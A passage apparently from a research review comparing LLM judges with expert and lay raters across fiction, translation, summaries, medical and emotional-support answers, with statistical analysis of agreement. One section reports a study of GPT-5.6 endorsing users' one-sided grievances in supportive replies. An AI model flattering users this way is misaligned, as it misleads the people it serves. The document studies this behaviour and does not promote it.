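Expert and lay raters took opposite views of the quality of the prompted models' prose, but both preferred the fine-tuned models. The gap between the two groups on quality was about 30 percentage points for the prompted models and 12 for the fine-tuned ones. Whether experts and lay raters agree can therefore depend on which works they see, and a study of only the fine-tuned passages would have found that they mostly agreed.

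The general readers also disagreed with one another. On the quality of the prompted passages, Fleiss' kappa was 0.41 for the trained writers but 0.08, barely above chance, for the general readers. Fleiss' kappa behaves much like the reliability of a single rater, so the Spearman-Brown formula can roughly estimate the reliability of a pooled verdict. By this estimate, three trained writers would together be about as reliable as 24 general readers.

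Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this because readers' tastes vary. Inattention would also lower kappa, although the team screened out people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations. Asking the same readers about the same pairs a month later would help separate the two causes, because readers who chose by taste should make the same choices again.

The experts had also written the human passages, so they were not a neutral panel and might have favoured prose from programmes like their own. But they then preferred fine-tuned AI prose to one another's work, which means such a bias can't fully explain their judgements.

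Clichés probably explain part of the gap between trained writers and general readers. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the more machine-like the software rated a passage, the less often trained writers chose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. The effect was much weaker among general readers. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce fewer of these patterns, so the gap could be smaller today.

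### What each group looked for

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave for their choices. It used the same 28 writers and kinds of passages as the larger study but a smaller group of 131 lay judges, and it decided each pair by majority vote. The experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and the lay judges did so in 44.0%. Majority votes make a group look more united than it is, which is why the experts' figure is higher than the roughly 73% of individual choices in the larger study.

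Lay judges chose the human passage on style in 52.7% of the prompted pairs, so the abstract's claim that they "consistently preferred AI writing" is too strong.

Lay judges mostly rewarded prose that was clear, well organised and easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they called a passage "moving" or "powerful" without explaining how it created that effect. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. Experts wrote an average of 126 words per explanation, compared with 79 for lay judges, and quoted more from the passages. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and whether an image served the theme. Experts who judged the same pair of passages often picked out the same detail, such as an overexplained passage in an imitation of Annie Ernaux.

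Experts and lay judges sometimes noticed the same thing and valued it differently. In one pair of passages, an expert praised the "idiosyncratic narrative voice" of the one full of internet slang. A lay judge found that passage hard to grasp and preferred the other for its simple language.

These explanations are only partial evidence of what drove the choices, because people can give reasons they thought of afterwards. The contrast also isn't absolute. In an interview after the study, one trained writer who learned that they had preferred some AI passages worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability".

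But similar results from other fields make the pattern more believable. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which people with some training in art understood complex pictures better than novices, and so found them more interesting. In another, experts and novices tended to agree about figurative paintings but not about abstract ones. Both results fit Lamb and colleagues' suspicion that the *Poetry* poems were too hard for untrained readers.

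### Translation

Disagreements about translations can be about correctness as well as taste. They matter to machine translation researchers, who have long used human ratings to decide which system is best.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated entries from the 2020 contest of WMT, machine translation's main annual conference. They used ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, including some by people. Six professional translators marked the errors in each set, with three ratings per passage. The penalty was 5 points for a serious error, usually 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a passage too garbled to understand.

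In the official Chinese-to-English results, crowdworkers ranked a professional human translation last of nine. The professional translators ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. But the crowdworkers compared each entry with an English reference translation, while the professionals worked from the Chinese original, so the difference was not entirely due to expertise.

Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowdworkers and another group of professionals both saw the original text and used the same scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, the two groups ranked the ten sets of translations almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 calculated from the published averages. For Chinese to English, the correlation was only about 0.3. The crowdworkers rated a machine highest, by 0.02 points, while the professionals rated both human translations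 well above every machine. Some of this difference must be noise, since each passage had one crowd rating and three professional ones, and several machines were nearly tied.

Even for English to German, the professionals saw much larger differences. Their averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowdworkers' ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. Linguists had reworded one human translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

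Some crowdworkers may also have been careless. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that fewer than half of the crowdworkers' judgments at WMT's 2019 contest came from people who had passed quality control.

Choosing the wrong raters can lead to wrong conclusions about AI. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity, after ratings by bilingual crowdworkers showed no significant difference between it and a professional translator. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, 2020) had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers compare the same system with a human translation. Both groups preferred the human translation, but the professionals did so by a wider margin (1.05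 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.38), and only their result was statistically significant. Agreement was low in both groups, with a kappa of 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers.

Five raters are too few to prove much about experts in general, but *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which re-examined the same claim, cites a larger project with a similar result. In all 11 languages tested, crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

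But experts who see too little of a work may judge it much as lay raters do. In a second experiment, Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators whether a machine or a human translation better conveyed the original meaning. When the translators saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

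Earlier research had found that crowdworkers could replace experts in judging translations. Läubli and colleagues point out that this research used older, worse translation systems, and that its "experts" were usually developers of translation software rather than translators. Lay raters can probably spot bad translations well enough, but they have more trouble with good ones, where the remaining errors are subtle.

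### Summaries

Studies of summaries have found a similar gap. *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) found that crowdworkers could not reproduce experts' ranking of summarisation systems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, adds that these crowdworkers judged the language of a summary better than its content. Their overall scores also followed language quality more closely than the experts' scores did, so a fluent summary with the wrong content could score well.

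*SummEval* (2020), a collection of human ratings of summaries, has both crowd and expert scores for the same texts. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of about zero. The crowdworkers agreed among themselves slightly more than the experts did in their first round, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports much higher agreement among the experts than among the crowdworkers in the same collection, but it compares how the raters ranked whole systems for relevance. Raters can disagree about single summaries and still rank the systems alike, because individual differences partly cancel out in the averages.

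Most of these studies assume that the experts are right without testing it. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, includes a test with known answers, in which people tried to detect errors that researchers had put into summaries. Crowdworkers with good records on their platform were right 62% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The freelancers' answers were clearly better, not just different, though the result doesn't show whether skill or effort made the difference.

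Practice has changed only partly in response. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that some researchers moved away from crowdworkers as generated text improved, and warns that lay ratings had often led to mistaken claims of superhuman performance. Two years later, *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found that most recent benchmarks for testing automatic measures of summary quality still relied on crowdworkers, mainly because they are quick; one team collected 7,000 ratings in a day.

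### When the public is the audience

Experts may be the wrong standard for work meant for the public, and Kaufman and colleagues accept this for some purposes. Popular film awards often go to different people from the Academy Awards, and a studio that wants to predict ticket sales may learn more from ordinary viewers than from critics. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise treat general readers as closer to the book-buying public, whose choices will decide whether AI books take sales from human authors.

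Lay readers are a good standard when the question is what people will enjoy. A publisher who wants a model judge to predict which thrillers will sell should test it against thriller readers, who would be more useful than a panel of prize-winning novelists. But lay readers differ in their tastes. If 57% prefer one kind of passage, a judge that always sides with the majority will be wrong about the other 43%. Readers who are paid to compare short passages may also choose differently from people buying a novel.

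The reply is much weaker when work can be wrong in ways its audience can't see. Mistranslation caused most of the serious errors that Freitag and colleagues found, and a reader who knows no Chinese can't tell that a fluent English sentence has the wrong meaning. That reader still wants an accurate translation, so a translator's rating reflects the reader's needs better than the reader's own rating does. The same is true of a patient reading medical advice. Poems rarely have errors of this kind, so a researcher who tests a model judge on poetry has to decide whose judgement the model should match before choosing the raters.

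## Why does agreement with lay raters not establish expert-level judgement?

A researcher may want a model judge to match experts but have only lay ratings to test it against, because lay raters cost less and are easier to find. High agreement with lay raters doesn't show that the model mostly agrees with experts, even if the lay raters themselves mostly do.

### Agreement doesn't pass along a chain

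Suppose a model and lay raters each pick the better essay in 100 pairs, and the model matches the lay majority on 80 of them. An expert panel judges the same pairs and matches the lay majority on 70. The model could match the experts on anywhere from 50 to 90 pairs.

The model differs from the lay raters on 20 pairs, and the experts differ from them on 30. Each pair has only two essays, so when the model and the experts both differ from the lay raters, they picked the same essay. The model and the experts therefore disagree only on pairs where exactly one of them differs from the lay raters.

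At worst, the 20 pairs and the 30 pairs don't overlap, so the model and the experts disagree on 50 pairs and agree on the other 50, which is no better than tossing a coin. At best, the 20 pairs are all among the 30. The model and the experts then agree on those 20 and disagree only on the remaining 10, so they agree 90% of the time.

In general, suppose the model agrees with lay raters on a share p of the works and lay raters agree with experts on a share q, where p and q add up to at least 1. The model's agreement with the experts then lies between these limits:

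lowest = p + q − 1

highest = 1 − |p − q|

If the model's disagreements with the lay raters were independent of the experts' disagreements with them, the model and the experts would agree on 62% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). But there is no general reason to expect independence, since the model might disagree with the lay raters for the same reasons as the experts, or for reasons the experts would reject.

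A model that always agreed with the lay raters would agree with the experts on 70% of the pairs, as the lay raters do. It would have to disagree with the lay raters on some pairs to agree with the experts more often. Once the model's agreement with the lay raters exceeds 70%, any further increase lowers the highest agreement it could have with the experts.

### Correlations have the same problem

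Many people wrongly assume that if A correlates with B and B correlates with C, then A must correlate with C. *The transitivity misconception of Pearson's correlation coefficient* (2009) reports that almost half of the 279 university students studied made this mistake.

The mathematician John Allen Paulos gives a counterexample from baseball in a column for Good Morning America. New York Yankees batters who hit more triples (hits that take the batter to third base) tended to have more hits overall, and those with more hits overall tended to hit more home runs. But triples and home runs were negatively correlated. A likely reason is that triples depend on speed and home runs on strength, and a player can get plenty of hits with either.

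*When is correlation transitive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proves how far this can go. If the model correlates with lay raters at a, and lay raters correlate with experts at b, the correlation between the model and the experts must lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The proof splits the model's ratings into a part that follows the lay ratings and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them, and does the same for the experts' ratings. Suppose the model correlates with lay raters at 0.8, and the lay raters correlate with experts at 0.22, as the students did with the poets in the previous section. Then:

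model–expert correlation = 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.98 × (correlation between the two remainders)

Here 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²) and 0.98 is √(1 − 0.22²). The first product is about 0.18 and the second is about 0.59 times an unknown number between −1 and 1, so the model's correlation with the experts could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.76. The unknown number measures whether the model and the experts differ from the lay raters in the same way, and the lay ratings contain no information about it.

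Let a be the model's correlation with lay raters and b the lay raters' correlation with experts. If nothing else is known, *When is correlation transitive* gives ab, the middle of the possible range, as the best single guess for the model's correlation with experts. Here that is only 0.18. The model's correlation with experts is guaranteed to be positive only if a² + b² is more than 1, so two equal correlations would each have to be above 0.71. If lay raters correlate with experts at 0.22, the model would have to correlate with the lay raters at about 0.98.

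*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a third of a given size. By the formula above, to guarantee a useful correlation between model and experts, such as 0.8, the model's correlation with lay raters and the lay raters' correlation with experts would each need to be about 0.95.

### Only disputed works separate the two standards

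In the example of the 100 essay pairs, the lay raters and the experts agree on 70. A model that matches one group on those 70 also matches the other, so we can tell whose standard it follows only from the other 30, where each choice it makes matches just one group.

A model that agrees with the lay raters on 80% of pairs could behave very differently on those 30 pairs. It might agree with the lay raters on all 30 and with both groups on 50 of the undisputed 70, so that it agrees with the experts on 50 pairs in total. Or it might agree with the lay raters on only 10 of the 30, with the experts on the other 20, and with both groups on all 70, so that it agrees with the experts on 90. A researcher who had only the lay ratings couldn't tell which was the case.

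A study of law exams shows something similar, with experts taking two opposing views of some answers. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 model judges mark the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners broadly agreed on 12 of the answers. The other three reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the case, a situation the official marking rules don't cover. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

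Over all 15 answers, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 3.6 Max correlated with the strict examiner at 0.67 and 0.64, more closely than with either of the other examiners. But on the three disputed answers their marks averaged 4.5 and 4.7, while the strict examiner's averaged 1.3. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the 12 undisputed answers. That is probably only part of the reason, since both models also marked the disputed answers lower than the rest. Still, a reader could not tell from the overall correlations that the models would give a middling mark to work the strict examiner considered nearly worthless.

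None of the 26 models consistently matched the strict examiner's marks on the disputed answers, and 22 averaged 5 or more. So when experts disagree with each other, nearly all model judges can give marks closer to one side's. The same could happen when experts disagree with lay raters.

### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared one model judge with experts and lay raters. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. GPT-4 then judged which answer was better. Ten registered dietitians and ten lay raters judged the diet answers, and ten clinical psychologists and ten lay raters judged the mental health answers.

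The team also ran the judge with an *expert persona*, prompting GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or clinical psychologist.

| Agreement on which answer was better overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with expert persona and lay raters | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4 with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

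Random choices would agree half the time, so 60% and 64% are poor results. But a researcher who had hired only lay raters would have found 80% agreement and seen no sign of a problem, since 80% is close to the well-known 2023 figure and higher than the rate at which the experts agreed with one another.

These percentages probably rest on very few judgments. All the figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the team had pooled each group's answers into one verdict per question. In that case, GPT-4 matched the lay raters on 20 of the 25 diet questions and the experts on 16. So where the two groups disagreed, it matched the lay raters on four more questions than the experts. In mental health, the difference was five questions.

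A difference of four or five questions could be chance in either field alone, but a difference in the same direction in both fields is more convincing. Szymanski and colleagues report a stronger result (p < 0.0001) than 25 pooled verdicts per field could produce, so the test presumably counted each person's answers separately. Ten people's answers to the same 25 questions are not 250 independent observations, because one unusual question can affect all ten people's answers.

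With the expert persona, GPT-4 agreed more with the experts and less with the lay raters, but on the same reading of the figures, each four-point change was a single question. The paper's abstract reports only the persona results, 68% and 64%, which makes the judge look slightly better than it was with the ordinary prompt.

The persona also had mixed effects on narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate or easier to understand. In dietetics, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. In mental health, its agreement with them on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. These figures are rough because there were only about ten questions of each kind, but they give little reason to think that an expert persona makes a model's judgements more like an expert's.

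### What GPT-4 missed

The experts and GPT-4 also explained their choices. The experts paid close attention to advice that was wrong or could do harm. One dietitian objected to an answer about diabetes because it did not warn of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist was alarmed by an answer that told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms.

GPT-4 often failed to mention such problems. Its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers and praise the answers for following the instructions. It also treated longer, more detailed answers as clearer, but the experts wanted answers a client could absorb. One psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

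GPT-4 and the experts both favoured answers that told people to see a professional, and in mental health they agreed 80% of the time on which answer was more accurate. GPT-4's explanations are weak evidence of how it chose, because it wrote them in reply to a follow-up question after giving its verdict.

Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 agreed more with lay raters than with experts because of how it was trained. Developers commonly adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and most of these raters are not specialists. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its results can't establish whether current models agree more with lay raters or experts.

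### Recent models also lean towards the crowd

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and far more material, drawn from MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers by six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. MultiPref describes the experts as "expert crowdworkers", so they may have been closer to the lay raters than a panel of established professionals would be.

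The two experts disagreed on about half the comparisons, so there was often no expert majority. Jha therefore looked separately at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and on another 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Some of the reversals must be noise. If two experts often disagree with each other, a second pair would sometimes both contradict the first, and we can't measure how often with only two experts per comparison. But Jha considers 9.2% a lower bound, because comparisons on which each group agreed internally are probably easier than the rest.

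Jha then had three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons. Each model judged every comparison twice, with the order of the two answers swapped. The next table counts only comparisons where the model gave the same verdict both times. The last two columns cover comparisons where the crowd and expert verdicts differed.

| Model judge | Agreed with crowd | Agreed with experts | Took the crowd's side | Took the experts' side |
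|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 39.5% | 33.3% |

All three models agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. But when the two groups differed, each model still agreed with the experts about a third of the time, and it matched neither group on 20% to 27% of the comparisons.

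The size of the lean depends on the method. Jha's planned method used all the comparisons, including those on which a model changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. It gives leads of only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models the confidence interval includes zero. Small technical choices had much larger effects. When Jha changed only the format in which one model gave its verdict, the model agreed with its own earlier verdicts 47.2% of the time.

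Nobody knows what causes the lean. Jha first suspected noise in the verdicts, but steadier judges leaned less, and they would have leaned more if noise were the cause. Jha also suggests that the models may have learned crowd preferences in training, much as Szymanski and colleagues suspected of GPT-4. Testing this would require training records that Jha didn't have.

### Why a short leaderboard hid the difference

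Despite these disagreements, Jha got the same ranking of the six models from the experts' verdicts as from the crowd's. A leaderboard ranks models by *win rate*, their average result over many comparisons, so disagreements about single answers can cancel out, as with the summaries in the previous section.

Switching groups changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that the difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a swap is more likely when the models are close together.

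The six win rates covered a range of about 20 points. If six models were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring models would be 4 points apart, and each of the five neighbouring pairs would have about a 6% chance of swapping ranks. The chance of at least one swap would be 28%. With ten models over the same range, it would be 86%. With twenty, neighbouring models would be only 1.1 points apart, each of the 19 pairs would have about a 34% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be 99.97%.

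These are rough estimates. Jha checked the method by repeatedly resampling the real comparisons, and the order changed 28% of the time, the same as the calculated figure for six models. But the calculation assumes even gaps between models, and the real gaps ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points. With the real gaps, it gives about 60%, so the match seems to be a coincidence. The general point holds regardless of the exact figures, because adding models to the same range always puts them closer together.

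Researchers sometimes validate a model judge by showing that it ranks a few chatbots in the same order as people do. In Jha's data, crowdworkers and experts ranked the chatbots in exactly the same order, even though the two groups often disagreed about individual answers. Matching rankings are therefore poor evidence that a judge can assess a single poem, diagnosis or report as an expert would.

### Two studies in which models sided with experts

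Model judges don't always agree more with lay raters than with experts. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-5.6 replied to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. The study aimed to distinguish replies that comfort someone from replies that also endorse their version of events, such as by agreeing that a friend was cruel after hearing only one side.

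The team worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours in three groups: soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing. Raters marked whether each behaviour was present in a reply and, if so, how strong it was. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 were the model judges. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies, and about three lay raters rated each of 90 replies, including those 60.

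The table gives *weighted kappa*, a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. The ranges cover the two model judges.

| Weighted kappa | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges and expert average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Model judges and lay average | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |
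| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The judges agreed more with the experts than with the lay raters, and they also agreed with the experts more than the lay raters did. Someone who tested them only against lay raters would have found a kappa of 0.42 at best and might have rejected them. Testing against lay raters can therefore make a model judge look worse than it is, as well as better.

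The lay raters had the most trouble identifying endorsement. The two experts agreed on 30 instances of it, and the lay majority found 18 of them. GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more when prompted to act as a friend than as a therapist, but the lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful.

The comparison with experts calls for caution because the study had only two, and they agreed with each other at just 0.40 on endorsement. The judges' higher figure doesn't mean that they outperformed the experts, because the average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than either expert's ratings alone. The judges and experts also used the same written rubric, while the lay raters used an adapted version, so the shared instructions may account for some of their agreement.

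The lay averages were also noisy, because they came from only three raters, and individual lay raters agreed with one another at a kappa of only about 0.27 on soothing and reframing and 0.08 on endorsing. Applied to these kappas as a rough guide, the formulas from the previous section suggest that a very large lay group would agree with the experts at nearly 0.8 on soothing and reframing. After the same correction, the judges are still closer to the experts than to the lay raters on those two, but not clearly closer to either group on endorsing.

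Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of conversations. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three models rated 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four sets, each with its own questions. There were 21 questions in all, such as how far the helper validated the other person's emotions.

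Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the team analysed most closely, agreed with the experts at a median weighted kappa of 0.60. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts, and 0.30 between Gemini and the crowdworkers. As in the study by Chi and colleagues, the model agreed more with the experts than with the lay raters, although here too, being compared with a pooled expert rating gave it an advantage.

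The crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the helper replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as nothing special. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give helpers credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words.

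### Why the results might differ

Jha, like Szymanski and colleagues, compared preferences between two answers, which leaves each judge to decide what makes an answer good. Chi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues instead asked about particular behaviours in a reply, using questions drawn from theories that experts in the field had developed. A model may follow an expert standard quite well when the prompt spells it out, but apply a standard closer to popular taste when it doesn't.

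Some of the results fit this explanation. Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed most on behaviours with clear signs in the text, and Gemini tended to match the experts best on those same behaviours. Its kappa with them was 0.86 for whether the helper encouraged the person to say more, which a rater can often judge by looking for questions. The kappa was 0.17 for whether the helper dismissed the person's emotions, which takes more interpretation.

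Szymanski and colleagues' results on narrower questions don't contradict this, even though GPT-4 matched the experts on only 55% of the clarity questions in dietetics. Those questions asked which answer was clearer without defining clarity, and GPT-4 and the experts judged it by different criteria.

The studies also used different models, fields and raters, any of which could explain the results instead. Model age probably isn't the whole reason, because Jha's judges were recent and their verdicts were still closer to the crowd's. A direct test would give one model the same works twice, once with an open question and once with an expert definition, and compare both sets of verdicts with those of the same experts and lay raters.

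### When lay agreement is informative

Agreement with lay raters is strong evidence of agreement with experts if the two groups nearly always agree on the works in question. If lay raters match experts on 95% of works and a model matches the lay raters on 90%, the model must match the experts on at least 85%. Correlations need to be very high to be this informative. The short-story ratings of the 41 quasi-experts in the previous section correlated with those of professional writers at 0.89. A model whose ratings correlated with the quasi-experts' at 0.8 could still correlate with the writers' at anything from 0.44 to 0.99.

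However, these limits hold only if all three sets of judgments cover the same works. A researcher who knows how well lay raters match experts on those works must already have the experts' ratings, and could compare the model with the experts directly. The researcher would have reason to infer the model's agreement with experts through lay raters only when the lay–expert figure comes from another study, and then the limits no longer apply. Even within one study, Freitag and colleagues found close agreement for one language pair and little for the other.

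Lay ratings can still rule a model out. If lay raters match experts on 95% of works and a model matches the lay raters on only 60%, it can't match the experts on more than 65%. So if earlier research gives good reason to think that lay raters and experts nearly always agree, a cheap lay test could identify a poor judge before anyone pays for a panel. But a poor result against lay raters is no reason to reject the model when the two groups often differ, as the emotional support study shows.

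Lay agreement is also useful when differences in quality are large and obvious, because both experts and lay people are likely to notice them. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using model judges to eliminate the weakest systems and then asking experts to compare the best ones. This seems sensible as long as lay people can see the weaknesses. Otherwise, a fluent but medically dangerous answer might survive the first round while a plain but accurate one is eliminated.

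As with popular fiction, a researcher may want to match the lay view. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions they rated, crowdworkers agreed with them more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may simply both have given generous scores. Still, ordinary readers could be a better standard than experts for predicting whether someone will feel supported. Predicting whether the reply will help that person is a different task, since a reply that endorses a mistaken grievance may feel very supportive.

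## How closely do model judges match professionals in writing, medicine and other work?

In direct comparisons, model judges match professionals much more closely in some kinds of work than in others. In creative writing, models with no special training or instructions have mostly done little better than chance. In hospital medicine, a group of three models agreed with a panel of specialists at least as closely as a second panel did. Results from 2023 or 2024 apply to systems that developers have since replaced.

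### Short stories in 2023

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, ran an early test of model judges against a live expert panel. Eight writers and writing teachers helped devise 14 yes-or-no tests of a short story's creativity. Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and master's students in creative writing, then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts per story. Professionals wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 based on the same plots.

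The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, and more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. On average, the professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests. Claude's stories passed 30%, the most of any model, and ChatGPT's passed 9%.

Three models then applied the same tests, and their verdicts had a correlation of about zero with the experts'. The stories differed so much in quality that, going by the pass rates, a crude judge that passed every professional story on every test and failed every AI story would have reached a correlation of about 0.5. So the models evidently couldn't tell the professionals' stories from the AI ones by the experts' standards, let alone judge the finer points of craft.

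### Choosing the better of two texts

Two years later, newer models still did badly on a simpler task. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five collections of judgements into the Writing Quality benchmark, in which a judge picks the better-written text in each of 4,729 pairs. Experts supplied the preferences in four of the collections, but 41% of the pairs come from the fifth, which uses crowd votes from Chatbot Arena.

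Models without extra training, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored between just below 50% and a few points above it. They did worst when comparing a human text with an AI text. In one example, a model compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with its own version of the same scene, a restaurant meal where the staff look down on the narrator. It preferred its own, calling it tighter and more emotional. The model spelled out "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", while Ernaux conveyed the same thing through a dish of tasteless white "pig slop". The trained writers in the study of imitated authors criticised this kind of overexplaining.

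Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also trained models specifically to judge writing. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and treated each edited version as better than the original. The best trained judge scored 74% on the benchmark. About a quarter of the benchmark's pairs come from the same collection, though not from the part used for training, so the score partly reflects how well the judge learned these editors' habits. But when nine experienced writers compared new texts, they agreed with the judge 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when it scored the two texts more than a point apart. Training on about a thousand expert edits therefore seems to have given a model some grasp of professional taste that much larger general models lacked.

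*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced another test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty models wrote the texts, in genres from poetry to advertising. The team removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors so that judges would have to choose by creativity, style and emotional effect. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the texts, and a pair went into the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. The annotators passed a test in critiquing creative texts but didn't need to be published writers, so "quasi-experts" describes them better than the paper's term, "experts".

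Fourteen general models, including o3 and Claude 4 Opus, chose the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time on average. For a single judge of all 1,800 pairs, that would be slightly better than chance, since luck alone would rarely produce more than about 52.3%, although the paper describes the result as indistinguishable from chance. The models still did far worse than the annotators, who must have agreed with the final choices at least two thirds of the time on average. This comparison favours the annotators, though, because their own votes decided the choices.

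The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* also reports that models trained to reason before scoring reached 81.8%. Only one model did so, the small RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and only in English. The three models of this type averaged about 65% over both languages. The best one picked the right text in 92% of the English poetry pairs, but there were probably only 25 pairs, since all the English poetry percentages are multiples of 4.

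In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several newer general models on a sample of 526 texts from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 chose the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. An older and smaller model, Qwen3-32B, scored highest at 63.9%, which is about the average of the three models trained to reason before scoring but well below the best. With a sample of this size, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

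### Human and AI sections of scientific papers

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar problem with academic prose. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), a report from Meta's research laboratory, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section at a time, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from well-written published papers. The two models wrote replacements of about the same length, then judged them against the originals. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which judged it.

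These figures match 33 and 44 out of 52. The study's small test set has 52 sections, so the figures probably come from only 13 papers. If so, only the lower figure could be close to chance.

Giving the judges a rubric made the result more extreme. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section, and judges that used these rubrics scored the AI version higher every time. The rubrics tended to be long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. AI-written sections scored well because they usually restated material from the whole paper, most of which the human writers had deliberately left out.

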